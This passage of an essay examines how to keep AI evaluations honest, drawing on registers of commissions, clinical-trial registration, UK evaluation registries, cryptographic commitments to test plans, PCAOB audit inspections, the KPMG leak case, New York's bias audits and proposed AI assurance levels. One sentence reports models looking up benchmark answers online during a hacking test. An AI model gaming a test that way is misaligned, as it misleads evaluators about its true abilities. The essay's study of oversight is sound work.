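Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that honest assessors pass 95% of safe systems and mistakenly pass 10% of unsafe ones. Nobody pressures them, but the commissioner orders n independent evaluations and publishes only a single pass. An unsafe system has a 1 − 0.9ⁿ chance of passing at least one evaluation, while a safe system almost always does. The more evaluations the commissioner orders, the weaker the published pass is as evidence of safety.

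| Evaluations ordered | Chance that an unsafe system gets a pass | Likelihood ratio of the published pass | A 70% belief in safety should become |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 9.5 | 96% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 | 85% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 | 78% |
| 20 | 88% | 1.1 | 73% |

Readers who don't know about the other evaluations will put the probability at 96% every time. Ten evaluations damage the evidence about as much as a commissioner who dictates the answer more than half the time, even though every assessor has behaved properly.

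A public register of commissions removes this advantage. The commissioner lists each evaluation before it starts, so readers know how many reports to expect. Suppose the register lists two evaluations and the commissioner publishes one pass. Readers who assume the missing report was a fail should lower their belief that the system is safe from 70% to 55%, which leaves the commissioner worse off than if it had ordered nothing. The commissioner gains nothing by withholding a fail if readers already count the missing report as one, and if it has an innocent reason, such as a cancelled contract, it can give it. In such a register, the withheld American red-teaming study would have appeared as a missing report.

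Commissioners have to register an evaluation before its result is known, or they will register only the ones that went well. Even then, a register of commissions doesn't cover a developer's private tests. A developer can run similar tests itself and hire an outside assessor once it expects to pass.

The table's figures also apply only if the evaluations are independent, and repeated runs of one test on one model usually aren't. If five evaluations shared all their errors, they would all pass or all fail, and the chance of a false pass would stay at 10%. If they gave identical results half the time and independent results otherwise, the chance would be about 25%. So a commissioner looking for a pass raises the chance of a false one most by changing something between evaluations, such as the assessor, the prompts or the model version.

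Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that it let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best version is ordinary product development if the company then releases that version, though its score will still include some luck. But the leaderboard did not guarantee that the version it listed was the one the public could use.

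Singh and several co-authors worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard and had complained about its treatment there. They disclose this and say they submitted private versions themselves to measure the effect. Their main recommendation is to publish every score and allow none to be withdrawn.

### Registered heart trials

Medicine has the longest experience with registers. A 1997 American law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database that opened in 2000. Researchers use it to declare a trial's primary outcome, the measure they will use to judge the treatment. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish trials that were not registered at the start.

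Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of them registered, only two (8%) did. However, 12 of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so almost half could have reported a success if the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards.

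This is a before-and-after comparison of a small group of trials, and Kaplan and Irvin say it can't show that registration caused the drop. The institute also became directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, and ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin's tables show that 18 of the 25 registered trials had received their first funding before the register opened, so those researchers committed themselves before publication but not before the trial began.

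Low success rates are also normal for very large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 such trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. The 57% success rate before 2000 therefore looks more unusual than the 8% rate afterwards, which fits the idea that researchers had been choosing their outcomes.

Registration doesn't stop researchers from switching outcomes if nobody compares the entry with the paper. In 2009 Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues examined 147 properly registered trials and found that 31% had published different outcomes from those registered. They could tell what effect the change had in 23 of these trials, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result. Ben Goldacre's team later checked 67 trials in five leading journals and found 58 with discrepancies serious enough to justify a letter to the editor. The team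 sent a letter about each one, and the journals published 23 of them.

Reviewers could catch this before publication, but in a 2013 survey by Mathieu and others, only about a third of those who had recently reviewed a trial had looked at its registration. *RegCheck* (2026) describes a tool that compares registrations with papers, which should make checking less tedious. An AI register would need someone with the time and duty to make the same comparison.

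### Missing reports in Whitehall

British government research had a more basic problem, because there was no complete list of it. In 2015 the charity Sense about Science asked Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal judge, to find out how much research the government was holding back. Sedley (2016) reported in *Missing Evidence* that only four of 24 departments could supply a full list of the studies they had carried out or commissioned. Ten said it would cost too much to produce one.

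Sedley found no recent evidence that officials had suppressed research indefinitely, but good evidence that they had delayed it. A frequent cause was "the Grid", the schedule on which the prime minister's advisers place government announcements. The head of the Science Media Centre told him that a 200-page report on mental health was delayed because two of its pages linked depression to the recession and its release clashed with a major speech on the economy. Sedley pointed out that delaying a report can do as much harm as suppressing it if Parliament has already debated the policy by the time it is published.

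Rutter's *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy* attributes the inquiry's findings to bad record-keeping. That is probably right about most of the missing studies, but bad records also help officials who want to bury a report, because one more missing report attracts no attention. Sedley could find only the cases that journalists and researchers already knew about, so his finding on suppression is weaker than it sounds.

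He recommended a central register and a commitment to prompt publication in every research contract. The government's first response was lukewarm, with a minister telling the House of Lords that departments could already publish in one place, the government's website (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 28th June 2017*). The Evaluation Task Force, a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, eventually built a register. Civil Service blog's *Public launch of the Evaluation Registry* (2025) reports that central departments have had to use it since April 2024. The public got access in March 2025. The original target was summer 2023, according to Civil Service World's *Public site for government evaluations delayed due to resourcing issues*.

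A department must register an evaluation within 12 weeks of approving it and before collecting any data, according to Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink's *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research*, official guidance updated in May 2026. If a department keeps failing to register its work, the Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Registry guidance* provides for a complaint to the statistics regulator and to the Treasury officials who oversee its spending. But departments can leave out evaluations that are exempt from disclosure under freedom of information law, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025).

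There is little evidence on whether departments comply. The Evaluation Task Force (2026) reported over 2,000 evaluations on the register, and said that 34% of major government projects had good evaluation plans, up from 8% in 2019. It measures the register's success by the number of users, the number of evaluations and feedback, none of which shows how many evaluations departments left out or published late. The Office for Statistics Regulation promised in *Welcoming the new Evaluation Registry* (2025) to take up delays with departments, and an annual list of overdue reports would be a simple way to show whether it does.

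Plans get less protection than results. Government Social Research, the civil service's social research profession, has a publication protocol that promises "advance publication of research protocols and analysis plans". Blumenau and his co-authors say that publishing plans in advance may be disproportionate, for example if a plan is commercially sensitive or the policy keeps changing. They also argue that a fixed plan can "insulate analysts from external pressures" to change the method after an unflattering result. A fixed plan does this only if someone other than the analyst's managers can see the original. As a middle option, they suggest emailing a time-stamped copy to the Evaluation Task Force. This prevents a department from rewriting the plan but still requires trust in another part of the same government.

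A register does not control what ministers do with the evidence. In interviews for the University of Bristol's *The Experience and Impact of Government Social Researchers*, researchers described colleagues contesting, sidelining or selectively using evidence.

### Tests that lose their value once published

Publishing an AI test can raise scores on it, because its questions may end up in the next model's training data, whereas publishing a trial plan doesn't help a drug lower blood pressure. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. Models can also look up answers during the test. Hamin and Edelman found this in at least 0.3% of the logs from a hacking benchmark whose solutions were online.

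The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, suggests keeping questions or answers private for this reason in *Best Practice*, its guidance for outside evaluators. It also tells evaluators to fix their objective before testing and to document every change they make to the procedure. Some results are also dangerous to publish, which is one reason developers have redaction rights. But if a test is secret, the assessor or commissioner could change the questions unnoticed.

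One answer is to publish everything except the questions, and to publish those once the test is over. Under the scheme in *LLM Olympiad* (2026), organisers announce the rules, budgets and scoring in advance. Developers submit a frozen version of their model before any question is revealed, and the organisers release the questions and test software afterwards. A group of research mathematicians tried part of this in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They posted ten unpublished research questions with encrypted answers, and released the solutions about a week later. This first round had no enforced rules or grading, so it could not produce formal scores. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a more formal benchmark, for which the organisers tested and graded four systems themselves.

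Released questions can't be reused, though, and writing new ones is expensive. Trask and colleagues instead tried to keep the questions permanently secret from the developer. They loaded Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a private set of safety prompts into a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory. The evaluators got the overall scores without seeing the model, and Google didn't see the prompts.

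Data in the enclave stays confidential unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer conspire. In this pilot the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model and employed half of the paper's authors, so the evaluators had to rely mainly on the chip manufacturers. Running the same test on another company's cloud would have been more convincing.

### Sealing a plan with a cryptographic commitment

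An assessor who must keep a test secret can still prove later that the plan did not change. The standard way is to publish a cryptographic commitment to the plan in advance, which hides the plan but lets anyone check it against the commitment once the assessor reveals it.

1. The assessor writes the complete plan, including the questions, the scoring rules, the pass mark, the number of runs and the version of the model.
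2. The assessor adds a long random string to the file. Without it, an outsider who knew everything except the pass mark could try every value from 1% to 100% and see which one fitted.
3. A standard program computes the file's hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The assessor publishes the hash somewhere with a reliable date that neither it nor the commissioner controls.
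4. After the test, the assessor releases the plan and the random string. Anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches.

The two properties that matter in a commitment are hiding and binding. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) defines hiding as revealing nothing about the contents, and binding as preventing anyone from opening the commitment to show different contents. The assessor can also seal parts of the plan separately, then open the scoring rules with the report and show the dangerous questions only to a regulator. The pass mark rarely needs sealing, because it doesn't tell anyone how to cause harm.

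A matching hash proves that the plan existed when the hash was published and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the plan was good, that the assessor followed it, that nobody had already run the test, or that there was only one plan. An assessor could publish ten hashes for plans with ten different pass marks and later reveal only the plan with the convenient one, which is selective publication again. A register that allows one sealed plan per commission would prevent this. The assessor could also refuse to reveal any plan, so a third party should hold a copy.

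The match also doesn't show that the company sells the model the assessor tested. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a further commitment meant to show this. The company commits to the model itself during the audit, and then supplies with each answer a mathematical proof that the committed model produced it.

### What AI evaluators publish now

Much public reporting on AI falls short of even the simpler promises. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the scores lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. Information about commissioning is also scarce. *Audit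 Cards* (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 and found that only three described how the auditor had been chosen, its conflicts of interest or its contract.

Publishing the pass mark before the test, which researchers call preregistration, is still voluntary. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers to state what result would have changed their conclusion. It gives full credit only if they also say whether they settled this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party.

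Some researchers have begun to preregister. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, registered its analysis plan and lists its departures from it. However, it dates the registration to before the paper went online, a weaker commitment than registering before seeing the data. A stronger example is a randomised trial run by the research group Active Site in mid-2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The preregistered measure was completing the core tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group did. The AI group did better on several individual tasks, but readers can tell that those gains were secondary because the researchers had named their main measure in advance.

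Preregistration is weaker when the researcher can try the test on the model first and register the version that gave the desired result. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a procedure and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this on questions with known answers, such as how many peer reviews from 2020 an AI had written, which should be none because public chatbots didn't exist yet. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models to find those that produced a false finding. In about 73% of cases, the false finding disappeared on the next model. They then preregistered their own experiment, and six of the seven misleading set-ups failed to reproduce the false finding on the first eligible model.

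Waiting for a new model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since more than a quarter of the false findings in the larger comparison survived. A developer also can't wait for the next model when it needs to know whether this one is safe. The closest it can come is to publish the pass mark before it starts training, when nobody knows the score, and let an outside assessor choose the questions.

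## Who checks the assessors?

Preregistration helps only if somebody compares the plan with the finished report, and most reviewers of medical trials never looked at the plan. In other fields, a second body checks the assessors. It can repeat a sample of their work, as engineering colleges did in the Gujarat back-checks. It can read their files to see whether the evidence supports the conclusion. It can accredit assessors, deciding who may do the work and barring those who do it badly. Courts can also act as a check if the law makes assessors liable to people who relied on a false report.

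| Check | What it catches | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeating a sample | Results that don't match the system | Judgments that nobody can measure again |
| Inspecting files | Skipped tests, and conclusions without enough evidence | Files that the assessor tidied up before the inspection |
| Accreditation | Unqualified or conflicted assessors, before they start | A qualified assessor who shades one report |
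| Liability | False reports that caused a loss someone can prove | Harm that nobody traces to the report, and assessors too poor to pay |

### When shading a report pays

Suppose an assessor is tempted to shade a report, making it kinder than the evidence allows, to win more work from the commissioner. Let G be the gain from shading, c the chance that someone checks the report, d the chance that a check detects the fault, and F the penalty. Shading does not pay if

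c × d × F > G

In an invented example, shading a report would bring in $200,000 of future contracts, a check has a 50% chance of detecting it, and the penalty is $2 million. Each check then costs a dishonest assessor $1 million on average, so the checker must examine more than 20% of reports to make shading unprofitable. The required share depends heavily on the penalty.

| Penalty | Share of reports that must be checked |
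| --- | --- |
| $250,000 | No share is enough |
| $500,000 | More than 80% |
| $2 million | More than 20% |
| $8 million | More than 5% |

The first row matters for AI because many evaluators are small nonprofits. An organisation that can't pay more than $250,000 faces an expected penalty of only $125,000, even if the checker examines every report.

Raising the penalty also has a drawback, because checkers make mistakes. If they wrongly fault 20% of honest reports and correctly fault 50% of shaded ones, they must examine a third of all reports to make shading unprofitable. At that rate an honest assessor would lose about $133,000 per report on average, which would drive sensible people out of the work. Heavy penalties therefore suit measurements that a second visit can confirm, and are much harder to justify for judgments such as a review of a developer's risk report.

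The condition also assumes that assessors know they are shading. A fine won't deter those who lean towards the client without noticing, though a check can still correct their report.

### Inspecting the auditors of American companies

The longest-running program for checking assessors' files began after Enron, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. Inspectors choose audits, mostly those with a higher risk of error, then read the documents and interview the audit team. The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in individual audits, naming the audit firm but not the client. It publishes criticisms of a firm's overall quality control only if the firm fails to fix them within a year.

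PCAOB (2024) reported that in about 40% of the audits its inspectors reviewed in 2022, the auditor had signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it, up from about 29% in 2020. These figures don't show that the companies' accounts were wrong, and they probably overstate the problem across all audits, because inspectors seek out audits that are likely to be deficient.

Daniel Aobdia, an accounting professor who spent two years at the PCAOB, used its confidential data to study how audit firms responded to inspections. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) summarises the results. After inspectors found a fault, the firm spent 9% more hours on that client's next audit than on audits nobody had inspected, and its partners spent 20% more. Two years later, the client was less likely to have to correct its published accounts.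 The same partners and offices also worked harder on audits that inspectors hadn't examined.

But 72% of inspected audits passed, and in those cases quality fell the next year and hours fell the year after. Aobdia, in *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, interprets this as auditors drifting towards the inspectors' minimum standard. A pass also makes an inspection the following year less likely, just as the firm learns how little it needs to do. The PCAOB employed Aobdia at the time but could not block the results, and this finding was unfavourable to it.

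Other research suggests that inspection improves audits. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, Defond and Lennox (2017) found that after inspectors reported more faults, auditors criticised their clients' financial controls more often, including at companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news once public oversight began, which suggests they trusted the figures more.

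When Aobdia's study appeared, the PCAOB inspected about 50 of roughly 1,000 audits a year at each of the largest firms. At that 5% rate, the invented example would require a penalty of more than $8 million. The real chance is higher for risky audits because inspectors target them, but that helps only as long as auditors can't predict which ones inspectors will choose. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that firms' own internal inspections are often predictable, and that teams concentrate their effort on the audits that will be inspected.

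### KPMG and the stolen lists

KPMG, one of the four largest firms, went further and obtained the PCAOB's confidential plans. Inspectors had faulted nearly half of the KPMG audits they examined in 2013, and 54% the next year. In 2015 the firm recruited Brian Sweet, a PCAOB supervisor. According to the charges in the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018), Sweet downloaded confidential material before leaving and told his new superiors which clients the PCAOB planned to inspect. Cynthia Holder, an inspector, kept supplying information and then joined KPMG herself. Another PCAOB employee, Jeffrey Wada, then leaked plans to her while seeking a job at the firm. The group reviewed the files of at least seven banks to reduce the risk that inspectors would find faults.

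The scheme lasted until February 2017, when someone inside KPMG reported it. The firm paid $50 million and admitted the facts in the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), including that senior staff had audit papers revised after the firm had issued its reports. The SEC also found that KPMG auditors had shared answers to training exams, including exams that an earlier SEC order had required because of previous failures. Some auditors changed the pass mark on the server and passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct.

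With the stolen lists, KPMG knew which audits PCAOB inspectors would open that year. The PCAOB's defences were weak because its staff hoped for jobs at the firms they inspected, the same problem that conflict-of-interest rules try to prevent among assessors. McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues report in *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss* that KPMG had also hired a data analytics company to predict which audits inspectors would choose. Even without a stolen list, a firm can predict a selection that follows a pattern, so a checker should pick at least part of its sample at random.

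The criminal penalties didn't last. An appeals court had decided in another case that a regulator's advance plans were not "property" under the fraud laws. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the government then conceded that it hadn't proved its case against two of the defendants, and in December 2023 the court sent the case back for dismissal. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reports that Holder's convictions were thrown out too, along with those of Sweet and two others who had pleaded guilty.

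In 2026 the doubts are about pressure on the PCAOB from above. Its latest reports show faults in only 8% of the inspected audits by the four largest firms, down from 20% a year earlier and 26% the year before that. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, calculates that random variation had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of producing a fall that large in the four firms' combined rate. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5%. In the meantime the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the board's budget. The PCAOB's new chair used to work for Ernst & Young.

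Audit firms see draft findings and can ask the board to change them before publication. Kramer suspects that the board removed some findings that its inspectors had proposed, partly because the dates on the four reports are spread over nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. Kramer admits that this is speculation, since the law keeps the process secret. The firms may have improved, as they had in the previous year, and a firm may have had good grounds for its objections. But the PCAOB published a study explaining the earlier improvement and hasn't published one explaining this improvement, which is much larger. Companies will eventually have to correct some of the accounts that these firms approved, and an unusually large number of corrections would be evidence that the inspectors had become too lenient.

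### Does a damaged reputation cost enough?

If assessors lose clients when people learn that they slanted a report, damage to their reputation could provide much of the penalty without a regulator. Audit firms have been punished this way, as when Arthur Andersen collapsed after Enron and the Japanese firm ChuoAoyama failed after a fraud at its client Kanebo.

These cases seem to be exceptions among the largest American firms. In *The consequences of reputation-damaging events for Big Four auditors*, Ege, Wang and Xu (2025) examined 110 embarrassing events that reached the media between 2007 and 2019. The firms lost clients afterwards, but the losses were brief and too small to matter economically. Even KPMG's theft did little damage. McKenna and her co-authors found that clients named at the trial became more likely to leave, but the firm's other clients did not, and KPMG's audit fees didn't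 change. It earned less from other services to the named clients, possibly because it gave them discounts to keep them.

However, firms do react to bad press. The University of Arkansas' *Study Finds 'Big 4' Auditing Firms Respond to Negative News Coverage* reports that researchers collected 4,253 negative articles about the four firms and found that the firms responded, more strongly when a firm's other clients had similar problems. Perhaps the firms worry about their reputation more than their clients' behaviour warrants.

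The penalty may be weak because large companies have only four big audit firms to choose from, and all four have had scandals. Outsiders also often can't connect a fault to a particular audit. *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality*, a working paper published by the PCAOB, reports that a company's share price rose after a clean inspection of its audit and fell after a bad one, but only when investors could tell which company's audit had been inspected. American law forbids the PCAOB to name the companies whose audits it inspects.

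A reputation for leniency can also win an assessor work, as it did in Gujarat, where plants kept hiring lenient auditors. So reputation deters assessors from shading their findings only if the people who would punish them for it also decide who gets the next job.

It is unclear whether concern for reputation is enough to keep AI evaluators honest. METR has no other line of business and depends on donations, so proof that it had shaded its findings could ruin it, much as Enron ruined Andersen. Developers also hire outside evaluators partly for credibility, so they have reason to avoid a discredited one. But someone has to catch the shading first. If few outsiders can see the evidence or rerun the tests, an evaluator's reputation mostly reflects how careful its reports look.

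### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied example of an AI audit requirement with little oversight. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job candidates and substantially assists or replaces a human decision. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

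The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool, although a rejected candidate might use the ratio in a discrimination claim. Auditors must not have helped build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, nobody accredits auditors, and no agency routinely repeats their calculations.

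For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some use no such software and each employer decides for itself whether its tool counts. An employer can decide that it needs no audit because a recruiter makes the final choice. Employers that expect a bad result have the strongest reason to interpret the law that way, so the published audits probably come from the employers with the least to hide. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people with expertise in these audits for *Auditing Work* and traced much of the trouble to vague definitions, which left auditors, vendors and employers to work out between themselves what the law covered.

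In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the city's enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Few complaints are to be expected, since candidates can't complain about software the employer never told them about. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, which failed to pass three-quarters of them to the right department. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

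By the deterrence condition, this enforcement is weak. Fines reach $1,500 for each day of unlawful use, or about $547,000 for a full year. If all 17 cases were real, the department's reviews detected about 6% of violations, so an employer that broke the law all year would expect to pay only about $32,000 even if the city reviewed everyone, and it reviewed almost nobody. Enforcement can fail even if few employers are cynical, because an employer that never expects a check has little reason to ask whether the law applies to it.

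### How much evidence an AI audit needs

A checker can't judge whether an assessor did a bad job without knowing how thorough the evaluation was meant to be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this, which describe how much the auditor verified and how much it took on trust from the company.

| Level | Length | Evidence the auditor needs | What can still go undetected | Rough cost |
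| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; the company's own statements | Deliberate concealment; practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some view of the models' internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; decision records; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
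| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; relevant internal messages; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering; inspection of hardware; unannounced visits; several separately chosen audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

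The methods also change with the level. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly runs its own tests on the system. At AAL-2 it also reruns a sample of the company's tests, which can expose selective reporting of favourable results, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3 someone other than the company must pay, and an oversight body can read the full report and inspect the audit itself. AAL-4 is meant to convince a reader who assumes the company is actively trying to cheat, such as a rival government that has signed a treaty.

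Brundage and his co-authors recommended in January 2026 that all frontier developers start with AAL-1 and that the leading ones aim for AAL-2 soon. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 with heavy investment. SecureBio's four days with OpenAI's Astra model would fall short of even AAL-1, the lowest level, which typically takes a few weeks. METR's team inside Anthropic has interviews, internal documents and an open-ended stay, which puts it around AAL-2. It isn't at AAL-3 because Anthropic withholds the model architecture and some of its customers' and lawyers' material.

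The levels would be most useful to readers of favourable reports. "We found no evidence of dangerous hacking ability" is weak evidence after three weeks of outside testing and much stronger evidence after a year with access to the logs. The levels also guard against what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the system it examined but wrong about the company. For example, a company's chatbot can be well protected when a more powerful model that only its staff use is not.

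A high level doesn't guarantee good work, since an auditor can have every log and read them carelessly. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, grant and withdraw accreditation, and sometimes have a second auditor redo the work with the same access. They proposed this months before the PCAOB's 8% result, which shows that one government can influence such a body, or at least lead people to suspect that it has. Part of their protection against such influence is to have several governments appoint and remove the board members and to fund the body from several sources. That would make it harder to replace nearly the whole board at once, as the SEC did at the PCAOB. The federal clearinghouse that others have proposed for assigning AI audits has no such protection.

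The paper is more cautious about liability, because auditors are tiny compared with the companies they examine and the threat of a huge lawsuit might drive them away from the most dangerous systems. A developer could also sue over an honest report that lowered its share price. The paper suggests legal protection for auditors who follow accepted good practice, as long as somebody remains liable if harm occurs. This protection seems right for a field where experts often disagree, but it lowers the penalty in the deterrence condition, so the other checks have to detect more.

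### Who could repeat an AI evaluation?

Repeating an evaluation requires a second organisation with the same access as the first. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators can usually question a model and read its answers but can't look inside it, and that they have days instead of weeks. Apollo Research and the British institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues also point out that replication depends on access to the same version of a model after the company has replaced it. The company may have withdrawn that version by the time anyone doubts the result.

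Models that anyone can download are the easiest to recheck, so the American and British institutes could each test the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and compare results. The strongest American models stay on their developers' servers, so the developers decide whether anyone can test them again.

The need for computing power and staff further limits who can check assessors. Adan and colleagues traced what the ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes did in its three published joint tests. In every test, the institutes that led it also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in two of the three, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office did so in one. The documents don't record Canada or Kenya running a model in any of them. Canada is rich, so money can't be the whole explanation, and the documents don't show whether it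 wanted a larger role.

The organisation best able to notice a mistake may be unable to recheck it. In the joint test of AI agents, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's researchers were well placed to spot the Kiswahili errors, but the institutes leading the test had built the scoring tools.

The African projects in the study show how easily evaluators can lose the ability to repeat a test. Only two had a high degree of independence. One, by Sunbird AI in Uganda, needed only about 20 hours on a powerful chip, paid for by a grant. The other, a South African study of sentiment in social media posts, used university machines and some rented ones. So a small evaluation can be cheap to repeat. But another team, which built the IrokoBench test of African languages, had to combine free computing credits from five companies, each with its own application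 and expiry date. None of the five projects that measured models' abilities documented access to computing power after the project ended, so they may be unable to run the same test on the next model. No project had access to a commercial model before its release.

Repeating frontier evaluations independently would also be expensive. If a second team redid one AAL-1 audit in five at full cost, the checks would add $60,000 to $120,000 to the average price of an audit. Security may be a bigger obstacle, because every additional team with deep access is another possible source of leaks. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping a frozen copy of each evaluated model for a year or so and letting a second team rerun the tests on the developer's premises. A second team would still be hard to find, because the few organisations with the necessary skill are mostly the ones whose work it would be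 checking.
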